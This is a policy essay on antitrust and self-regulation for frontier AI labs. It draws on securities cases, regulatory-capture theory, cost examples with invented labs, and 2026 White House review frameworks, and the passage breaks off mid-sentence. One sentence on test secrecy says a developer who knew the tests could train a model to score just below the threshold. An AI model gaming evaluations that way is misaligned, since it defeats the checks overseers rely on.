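Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They relied on private telephone lines to member firms for fast access to prices and trades. In 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why, and his business suffered. If the exchange had been an ordinary trade association, this would clearly have been a group boycott. The exchange argued that antitrust law did not apply because Congress had told it to regulate its members.

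In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court ruled for Silver. It said the securities laws displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the securities laws work. The SEC at the time had no power to review how the exchange applied a rule in a particular case, so if antitrust courts stayed out, nobody would review the decision. The exchange might have been able to justify cutting the lines, but not without telling Silver the charges and letting him answer.

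In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), a small investor sued over the fixed commissions that the exchange's members had charged in one form or another since 1792. Price fixing is ordinarily per se illegal, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the exchange because Congress had given the SEC direct power over commission rates and the SEC had actively used it. If a court could forbid rates that the SEC allowed, the exchange would have had to obey two regulators with different aims.

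By the time the Court ruled, the SEC had already abolished fixed commissions, effective 1 May 1975. Customers were therefore protected, but they had waited four decades for the agency to use a power it had held since 1934. This kind of immunity moves the decision from a jury to an official, so customers' protection depends on how diligent that official is.

The same reasoning would help AI labs if Congress created a supervised body. Suppose that body required every frontier lab to give evaluators 60 days, and an agency with power over review windows studied and approved the rule. Customers who sued Alder, Birch and Cedar over the delay would probably lose, as Gordon did. If the agency had power only over test methods, the delay would be closer to the cut telephone lines in *Silver*.

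An executive order could not have achieved this by itself. The SEC's authority comes from securities laws, which do not mention testing AI models. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves a private body's standards for the electricity grid, and the FTC approves a private authority's rules for horse racing, so Kahn's description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations is too narrow. Congress passed a separate statute for each arrangement. The labs' first plan, with federal oversight under an executive order, would therefore have looked like FINRA without necessarily having FINRA's protection.

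### A body with no agency above it

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for private, independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. A body outside government is harder for a president to influence, and such influence is a reasonable concern after the unexplained export controls in June.

Enforcement would be difficult. FINRA can put a brokerage out of business because Congress gave it that power. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could punish Cedar for skipping a test by publicly withdrawing its approval. It could also ask its members to stop dealing with Cedar, but that would be organising a boycott. In *Radiant Burners*, a gas burner manufacturer sued over a similar boycott. An unsupervised body's antitrust risk increases as its penalties become more effective.

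Certifying auditors also creates a legal risk, because auditors compete with one another. If three of the biggest customers for AI audits agreed to hire only certified firms, a firm denied a certificate would lose much of its market and could sue. Clear criteria, written reasons and an appeal would help the authority show a legitimate purpose, but they would not make it immune from liability. The Supreme Court said in *Northwest Wholesale* that good procedure does not settle whether a private group's decision restrained competition.

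#### The 2004 standards Act

In the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, Congress gave private organisations that write voluntary standards the same antitrust benefits as joint research ventures. Courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and the organisations face single instead of triple damages if they notify the agencies in time. The Act also covers testing products against a standard, so it could apply to model evaluations.

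To qualify, an organisation has to follow procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body run by three labs would have trouble showing balance, so it would probably need voting members from smaller developers, customers and independent researchers.

The Act's most important gap is that it protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), which predates the Act, involved an official of the leading maker of a boiler safety device who was also vice-chairman of one of the society's subcommittees. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and his company's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that a rival's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. Today a society that had filed its notice would pay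 only single damages in such a case, but the company behind the scheme could still owe triple damages.

Suppose Alder's engineers steer the authority towards a test that Cedar's models fail for reasons unrelated to safety, and Cedar loses $20 million. Cedar could recover at most $20 million from the authority but $60 million from Alder. That seems a sensible way to divide the risk, since Alder had the motive. But because Alder still faces triple damages, the Act does little to reassure lawyers who advise labs to stay away from one another. The Act also does not cover price setting, market division, or exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not require.

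#### The dentists' warning

Making a body a government agency does not solve the problem if competitors still make its decisions. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency by law, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shopping-centre kiosks began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and their suppliers to stop. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. The FTC brought a case, and the board claimed the immunity that state governments have.

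In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the board. It held that a board controlled by active market participants has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not be a competitor itself. The Court observed that professional standards can become mixed with private interests in ways that even the people involved find hard to see, and it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

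The decision concerns state agencies, so it does not directly govern a private AI body or a federal one. But frontier lab employees who test models are in much the same position as the dentists. They know most about which models are dangerous, and their employer gains if a cheaper rival has to stop. An administration that created an AI board and filled it with lab executives would repeat North Carolina's arrangement at the federal level, where the state-action doctrine offers no protection.

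### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs already share one organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement, describes the Forum's work as advancing evaluations and benchmarks and building a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Anthropic's launch summary adds sharing knowledge with policymakers and academics, and mentions a planned advisory board.

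A company can join the Forum if it develops and deploys frontier models as the Forum defines them, shows a strong commitment to safety and is willing to contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. These conditions exclude most of the people the rules would affect, including small developers and customers. Existing members also have discretion over what counts as a strong commitment.

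The Forum limits its antitrust risk mainly by doing little that could restrain competition. It publishes technical advice that members are free to ignore, and it does not tell them when to release a model. A March 2025 agreement limits members' confidential exchanges to security flaws, outside threats and dangerous capabilities, which excludes prices and launch dates. Members have been cautious even within those limits. The Forum's director testified that they had not discussed how to counter distillation.

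| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, by law | No | No law requires it |
| Who approves its rules? | The SEC | It issues advice, not binding rules | No government agency, as reported |
| What happens to a member that breaks them? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No public system of penalties | Not yet announced |
| Is there an outside appeal? | To the SEC and the courts | No | None announced |

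The Forum could write test methods now without much legal risk, but it could not make anyone use them. If the new authority has no more power than the Forum, the labs seem to have little need for a second organisation, unless they want one with a more independent board or one they can set up without Meta's consent.

### Choices that decide whom the body serves

FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber industry governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that such a majority can drift as the outside members acquire interests of their own. The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. On a board with five public members and four from labs, the public members can pass a strict test by simple majority. If the board needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, the four lab members can block any rule by voting together.

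**Funding.** Industry money is hard to avoid, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom the labs would otherwise hire. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that graded them. They propose that the labs pay for shared testing equipment, and that only money from outside the industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. If Alder provides 40% of a voluntary budget, it can threaten to withdraw that money whenever it dislikes a result. A compulsory fee set by a fixed formula removes that threat.

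**Membership and access.** If the founders can refuse applicants, they can use the authority's approval to keep rivals out. If labs are free to leave, they may all quit over a strict rule. FINRA avoids both problems because it has statutory backing, which a private body cannot give itself. Independent evaluators also need guaranteed access to models. Labs currently grant it at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time, so an evaluator may see only what a lab chooses to show. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, accepts a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

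The authority could publish drafts of its rules, how each member voted, how long each review took and whether the lab released the model before fixing a fault. None of this would help an attacker, and it would let outsiders notice if, for example, the founders' models always passed in ten days while everyone else's took 30. The authority could not publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon would be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

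Giving a public official the power to reject or rewrite the rules is the labs' best route to antitrust protection and also the public's best protection against the labs. That power has to exist in law: in 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the horse-racing law because the FTC could not change the private authority's rules, and Congress added that power within weeks. The official also has to actually review the rules. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers had jointly set fees that took effect unless the state objected, and in some states officials had barely looked at them. The Supreme Court refused to treat the officials' silence as supervision. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it let a 60-day window take effect without asking what evaluators find after day 30.

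## Do jointly negotiated rules favour the companies that negotiate them?

Most of the direct burden of the US review rules so far falls on the labs that helped write them, so the rules are poorly suited to crushing smaller rivals. But those labs could still gain indirectly, for example if customers start to insist on government-reviewed models, or if a mild voluntary rule delays a strict law.

### Why a company might want regulation

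George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry with political power would want rules instead of cash, he argued, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, while a rule can keep them out. For example, the agency that licensed American airlines had not let in any new trunk carriers since 1938. Industries also want the government to hold back substitutes for their products and encourage complements. Butter producers, for instance, would like less margarine and more bread.

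Economists now call this regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that capture happens because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than many consumers (summarised in ProMarket, 2021). In the earlier example, a joint delay cost each of ten million subscribers $3. A subscriber has little reason to lobby Congress over $3, but three labs that stood to share $30 million might do so.

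Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. But they were also looser in states with better roads, which heavy trucks were less likely to damage, so the public interest seems to have influenced the limits too.

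According to a critique in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary, Stigler claimed too much and treated each industry as if its companies all wanted the same thing. His theory also does not easily explain why the government removed many controls on airlines and trucking in the 1970s and early 1980s, although those controls had supposedly benefited established companies. Stigler gives a good reason to be suspicious of rules that an industry likes, but his theory does not hold in every case.

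*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can harm competitors by making their costs go up. If it instead cuts its own prices to drive a competitor out, it loses money first and has to hope to recover it later. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) explains that raising a competitor's costs is more credible because it can pay off immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. A company can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. The idea goes back to a 1968 analysis of the coal dispute in *Pennington*, in which large mines and a union sought wages that small mines could not afford.

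Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that groups with different motives can form an alliance behind the same law. As Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers might not have won on their own, since few politicians would defend a law on the grounds that it helps smugglers. Yandle wrote that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025).

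The theory leaves open whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. It also allows one person to be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. A chief executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also run a company that would profit from the rules meant to prevent it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

### A review that costs $20 million

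Suppose a review regime costs each lab $20 million a year for secure computers, extra staff and an outside auditor. Alder, the largest of the invented labs, earns $20 billion a year, so the review costs 0.1% of its revenue. A newcomer called Elm earns $100 million a year, so the same review costs 20% of its revenue. The real gap could be wider. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year, and $20 million is about 0.03% of that.

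If Elm was making a profit of $15 million a year, it now loses $5 million a year and may have to close. If it closes, and half its customers move to Alder, they bring $50 million in sales. If Alder keeps 40% of those sales as profit, it gains $20 million, which equals the cost of its own review. If two labs like Elm close, Alder gains $20 million more than its review costs, even if nobody at Alder planned it.

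The result depends heavily on how officials design the regime.

| Design | Alder's annual cost | Elm's annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab pays for its own review | $20 million (0.1% of revenue) | $20 million (20%) |
| Review only above a capability threshold | $20 million (0.1%) | Nothing until its models cross the threshold |
| Review only above $500 million in revenue | $20 million (0.1%) | Nothing |
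| A public evaluator does most of the work | $1 million (0.005%) | $1 million (1%) |

A capability threshold reverses the first result, because only Alder pays. How long this lasts depends on whether the threshold moves. If it is a fixed test score, Elm will cross it as its models improve, perhaps a year after Alder did, and will then owe 20% of its revenue. If it covers only models close to the current best, Elm can remain exempt for as long as its models are far enough behind. The classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 could set a fixed score, while the August framework's reported reference to "state-of-the-art" models suggests a moving threshold.

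A revenue threshold is simpler, but it would let Elm release a dangerous model without review. A lab whose revenue rose from $490 million to $500 million would also suddenly owe $20 million, or 4% of its revenue, and might prefer to stop growing or sell itself to Alder.

With a public evaluator, Elm needs only enough staff to answer questions and hand over the model. Somebody still has to pay the other $19 million for each review. If Alder and Elm split the $38 million for their two reviews in proportion to revenue, Elm would pay about $190,000. But public money does not guarantee a neutral test. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing evaluations. A government tester who borrows Alder's methods may check for the faults that Alder already knows how to fix.

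### Who gains from the terms agreed so far

The August framework reportedly covers only closed models at the frontier, and the Joint Commitment applies only to its six signatories. Elm would therefore have no compliance costs under either. If the negotiating labs have gained an advantage over smaller ones, it has to come from something else.

#### A seal of approval

The most plausible source of any advantage is a reputation for being "government-approved". Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs fear this reputation will entrench closed models. Suppose a bank is choosing between Alder's model and Elm's open-weight model, and its engineers think them equally good. If the bank's risk department accepts only models that the government has reviewed, Elm loses the contract even though no law requires a review. Elm could not have solved this by spending more on safety, because it does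 not know whether officials would accept its model.

Officials could reduce this advantage by letting any developer apply for a review, or by forbidding labs to advertise their reviews. Opening reviews to every developer would bring back some of the cost problem, because Elm might have to pay for a review it does not legally need.

#### Open-weight models

Closed and open-weight models are substitutes, like butter and margarine in Stigler's example. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Their safety argument does not depend on that benefit. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot withdraw access or repair the safeguards on other people's copies, as Amodei has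 argued.

The defenders of open models have commercial interests too. An open letter of 24 July initially had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, so it gains when more companies can run their own.

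By early August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), including OpenAI. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Google also joined. Anthropic did not, but replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia and Meta later signed the Joint Commitment alongside the closed labs, so the companies negotiating with the White House have different interests in how the government treats open models. This may help explain why the August framework left open models out, though nobody has published who asked for what.

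#### Trusted partners and invited guests

Suppose a hospital group is one of the "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409, and uses its early access to connect Alder's model to its security systems. By the time Elm can offer a competing product, the hospitals have less reason to switch. Partners can gain too, because a security company with early access can build a product before its competitors do. Some favouritism is unavoidable, because the scheme is meant to help defenders before attackers get the model. Published criteria for choosing partners would at least let a company see why it was rejected.

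The government also chose whom to consult. In May it briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans for an executive order, according to a New York Times report cited in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present in August.

Small companies often do better when politicians decide openly. Stigler found that under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. But that influence comes from many firms complaining to their representatives, and small firms have much less of it if officials invite only the largest companies to discuss a draft.

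### The charge of capture

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who should write them. He calls the leading labs a cartel that is using fear to get competition rules bent in its favour.

In 1975 the SEC chose three credit-rating agencies whose grades would count under its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Gomez notes that there were still only three 25 years later, all paid by the companies they graded, and that they later gave subprime mortgage securities the highest grade. The SEC had recognised several others in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back to three. Gomez's second example is the exemption from European competition rules that carmakers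 obtained in 1985. They had argued that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

The comparison with rating agencies fits the Joint Commitment better than the August framework, because the commitment's signatories choose and pay their own auditors, while government officials carry out the framework's reviews. The comparison best fits the planned standards body, which would certify auditors and could exclude newcomers.

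Two days later Gomez said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Cohere has its own interest in this argument, because foreign buyers who distrust American labs are likely customers. It sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, and in June Gomez had warned against renting AI from foreign providers (Nolan, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, 2026). Cohere also signed the open-weights letter and said that AI would otherwise be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control" (BetaKit, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

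Gomez does not object to every voluntary deal between labs and the White House. His company, Cohere, made the White House voluntary commitments in 2023, according to Axios' *Good regulation will make for better business* (2023), but joining a pledge is different from letting a few rivals set the terms.

David Sacks has made the charge for longer, and mainly against Anthropic. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's consent to release models or sell chips. He allowed that its motive might be ideological rather than a wish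 to shut out competitors, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

By August he was calling a proposed AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for licences. Kahn quotes him predicting that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A queue would hurt Elm more than Alder, because Elm may have only one new model to sell, while Alder can keep selling its existing products.

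Sacks's argument is strongest against a compulsory licence for every developer and weaker against the August framework, which leaves out the open-weight models he wants to protect. He also preferred Hassabis's industry-funded standards body to direct federal regulation, although Stigler's theory gives at least as much reason to worry about such a body.

### The replies

In a post on X in mid-August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. His main example was SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which he said exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The law does exempt those companies from its heaviest duties, but they must still report serious safety incidents if they train very large models. He added that Anthropic had asked the government for tougher tests of frontier models than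 of less capable ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had answered Sacks similarly in 2025, arguing that simple rules with thresholds for startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

Review also delays the leading labs' own models, which can shorten their lead. Suppose Elm is 120 days behind Alder, and the government holds Alder's new model for 30 days but does not review Elm's. Elm's equivalent model then arrives 90 days after Alder's instead of 120. If each day of lead is worth $5 million to Alder, the delay costs it $150 million, many times the cost of the review itself. Amodei similarly thinks a slower pace at the frontier would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers. A follower that learns by studying Alder's released models would gain less, because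 its own work would also start 30 days later.

Leaving open-weight models out of the framework may help their developers. Nolan reports that some observers expect companies trying to catch up to benefit from facing fewer regulatory obstacles. Whether this benefit outweighs the lack of a seal showing that officials have tested the model probably depends on the customer. A student looking for a cheap chatbot is unlikely to ask about testing, but a bank may. Cohere sells to banks, so it has more to lose from not having a seal than a developer whose users are mostly hobbyists.

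A rule may be good even if the labs profit from it. The economist Puller writes that Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators, then lobbied for stricter energy standards to gain an advantage over less innovative rivals. The standards could still save households electricity. Kahn makes a similar argument about restaurants. Large chains find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules.

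A company's motive for supporting a rule does not settle whether the rule is justified, and the rule's benefits must still be weighed against its harm to competition. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug approval may protect patients overall, but large companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators, and the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. If a rule that applies only above a threshold would provide the same safety, officials have little reason to accept such harm to competition.

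Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the labs could form a lasting cartel, because their executives are too competitive and Zuckerberg does not want to join one. This reasonably answers Gomez's choice of word, but the labs could benefit from a jointly negotiated rule without the continued cooperation a cartel needs. Once they have agreed on a favourable rule, they can leave its enforcement to the government.

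### What would tell capture from caution?

Researchers could adapt Stigler's truck study to test this charge by checking whether reviews take longer, or officials impose stricter conditions, when a model competes more directly with the labs that negotiated the rules. But the models closest to the frontier are usually both the most dangerous and the most competitive, so strict treatment of them may reflect either safety concerns or favouritism. To separate the two, researchers could compare two models with similar results on tests for hacking or weapons design, only one of which threatens the leading labs' sales.

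| Evidence | What would suggest capture | What exists by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The labs' edits to the August draft | They asked for terms that mainly burden or exclude rivals | Nobody has published the edits |
| Length and outcome of reviews | The negotiating labs' models pass faster than equally risky ones | No published figures |
| Customers' purchasing rules | Buyers reject unreviewed models that are just as safe | Smaller labs' fears, but no figures |
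| Positions on rules that cost only the leaders | The labs oppose them | Mixed |

The last row has the most evidence. In May, some companies pushed for a shorter review window, which suggests they saw review mainly as a burden on themselves. Anthropic has since delayed its own training, which costs it money and imposes nothing on its rivals. But the labs have also asked for permission to slow down together, which would protect each of them from losing ground to the others.

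Public positions on state bills are easier to check than private edits. Axios reported that in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue for penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anyone can read both versions to see which developers each would cover.

The labs could also benefit at the public's expense without harming any competitor. The Joint Commitment has no penalties, and if it persuades Congress that a law is unnecessary, its signatories avoid stricter duties while Elm loses nothing and may gain. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways, and someone who expects a law to do more harm than good could welcome Congress not passing one. Comparing large and small labs would not detect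 this kind of capture. Researchers would need to compare the commitment with the law Congress would otherwise have passed, and it is much harder to establish what that law would have been.

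## What would make a jointly negotiated rule legitimate?

People who took no part in writing a rule can seldom prove why a lab supported it. They can more easily check how officials and companies made it, and what anyone can do about it afterwards. Four tests cover most of what they could reasonably ask before accepting the rule as legitimate:

1. **Legal authority.** Whoever made the rule had a legal power to make it, or else companies are truly free to refuse.
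2. **A fair hearing.** People affected by the rule can put their case before officials settle the terms, and officials have to answer them.
3. **Published terms.** Anyone can read what the rule requires and work out whether it applies to them.
4. **Enforcement and revision.** Somebody can act when a company breaks the rule, and somebody can change the rule when it turns out to be too strict, too lax or out of date.

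These four tests concern procedure, so an agency could pass them all and still make an unwise rule, such as one with a review window that is far too long. Neither of the two main agreements of 2026 passes all four.

| Test | August framework | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An executive order, with no statute requiring review | The companies' own promises |
| Fair hearing | A few large labs saw the draft; no public comment | Six signatories; no known public comment |
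| Published terms | No | Yes, though some are broad |
| Enforcement and revision | No known penalty, appeal or procedure for changes | No penalty; the signatories and officials have added deadlines |

The Joint Commitment does better on publication. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump posted the text on the day of the signing, under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Customers can therefore compare what a signatory promised with what it did.

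Enforcement is the commitment's main weakness. The task force that oversees the commitment has no statutory authority of its own, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force. New penalties would probably need an act of Congress. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

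### Can a lab refuse a review?

A purely voluntary framework needs little legal authority, because anyone may ask a company for help. The government needs much more if companies cannot safely refuse. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but critics on the left and right think the administration has created a licensing system anyway.

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that officials now decide, without explicit power from Congress, when companies may release their best models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), he points to the June export controls on Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

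Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar view from the opposite political direction. Nolan reported that Thierer complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked likely to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The two June episodes are good evidence that the government can put heavy pressure on a lab, but weaker evidence about the framework, which officials completed later. Nobody has publicly shown that the government punished a lab for declining a 30-day review. But outsiders might never hear of such a case, since they do not know which models the government has reviewed or which labs have refused.

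Conner also worries about favouritism. He argues that the present arrangement would allow the administration to secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election and leave out the Democrats. He has no evidence that it has done so. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been justified. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

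### The dispute over the unpublished framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. They included the Center for American Progress, the R Street Institute, and consumer and civil-liberties groups. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and procedures. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and encourage regulatory capture. They added that Congress could hardly write a good law on frontier AI without knowing how the administration already reviewed it.

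The order lets officials classify the benchmarking process, but the administration has not published a full defence of this secrecy. There are good reasons for it. A hostile government that knew the exact tests would learn which hacking abilities American officials can detect, and a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Labs may also share more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep it confidential.

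All these reasons apply to the tests and their results, but they do not explain why the public cannot know when the 30 days begin or whether a lab can appeal. The order gave officials only 60 days, which may excuse them for skipping a long consultation in June and July. It does not excuse them for leaving the finished document unpublished, since publishing it takes little time.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) uses export controls as a model for deciding what to publish and what to keep secret. For decades the government published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell which products the controls covered, but it kept its methods of assessing those products classified. For AI, it could publish a threshold for the computing power used in training, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

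With a computing threshold, a developer would at least know in advance whether to expect a review. But De Mooy warns that the threshold is only a rough screen. Developers can plan their training to stay under it, and better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. Additional training that takes little computing power can also give a finished model new abilities without pushing it over the threshold. She would combine the threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and let officials update both.

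Several of her other proposals would reveal nothing about the tests:

- A lab could release its model when the review period ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.
- Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited delay, and officials would give written reasons.
- A lab could appeal to a different government authority.
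- Officials would publish criteria for early access. About 100 organisations had such access by early August, and nobody outside the process knew how the government had chosen them.
- The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, for how long and with what result.

If the government reviewed only three or four models, readers could guess which lab each of the yearly figures referred to. That is a reason to delay publishing some details until after a model's release, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret.

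### Three procedures that a voluntary deal avoids

American law already has procedures for involving companies in writing the rules that will bind them. The labs and the White House used none of these procedures, and probably were not required to.

#### Notice and comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, and explains the final rule. The agency has to respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency has not reasonably justified.

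This would help Elm, the small invented lab from the earlier example. Elm could object that nobody has defined a "state-of-the-art" model. If the agency ignored the objection, Elm could ask a court to send the rule back. Under the August framework, Elm can only write to the White House, with no guarantee of an answer.

The Act does not apply to the president or to general statements of policy that bind nobody. It also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency can skip the comment period if it has good cause, such as an emergency. The administration could probably rely on more than one of these exceptions.

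But a court may treat a programme as a binding rule even if the agency calls it voluntary. In the late 1990s the federal agency for workplace safety invited thousands of employers with dangerous workplaces to join a "cooperative" programme. Those who joined had to take precautions that went beyond existing law, and in return the agency would cut their chance of a full inspection by 70% to 90%. Those who refused could expect an inspection. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the programme was a binding rule and struck it down because the agency had not invited public comment.

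If officials had a written policy of imposing export controls on labs that refused review, the framework would look much like that programme. The known facts don't show such a policy. Critics infer the threat from what happened to Anthropic, and a judge would also have to consider the exception for military and foreign affairs. Someone would also have to sue, and a lab that fears the government's displeasure is unlikely to do so.

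#### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control how officials take advice from groups of outsiders. If the president or an agency sets up or uses such a group, the group needs a charter and a membership that fairly balances points of view. It has to announce its meetings, hold them in public unless an exception applies, and let people see its records. A committee of frontier labs alone would have trouble meeting the balance requirement.

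Meetings between the White House and executives usually fall outside the Act, which does not cover officials who listen to people's individual opinions, even when several people are in the same room. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, a federal appeals court said that an advisory committee generally needs an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose.

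Groups made up entirely of federal officials are also exempt. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force met many energy executives in 2001, and two campaign groups argued that some had in effect become members. The same court disagreed in *In re Cheney* (2005), holding that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or veto over the committee's decisions.

The Super Intelligence Force would probably be exempt for the same reason. Each of the six companies that met it on 3 December could refuse to promise a deadline, but that is different from vetoing an official decision. A challenger could reply that the deadlines were the only decision made that day and required the companies' consent.

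It is less clear whether the July edits to the August framework involved an advisory committee. If officials formed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into a group and asked for its joint recommendations, that group might count as one. If each company answered separately, or the three organised themselves, they probably would not. Antitrust law gives the labs less reason to work separately, because joint edits are a form of petitioning and therefore fairly safe. The labs could lawfully send one common document, but doing so would strengthen the case that they should have written it in public.

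#### The Negotiated Rulemaking Act

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 is the closest thing in US law to an official method for what the labs and the White House have been doing. As Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, explain, it works roughly as follows:

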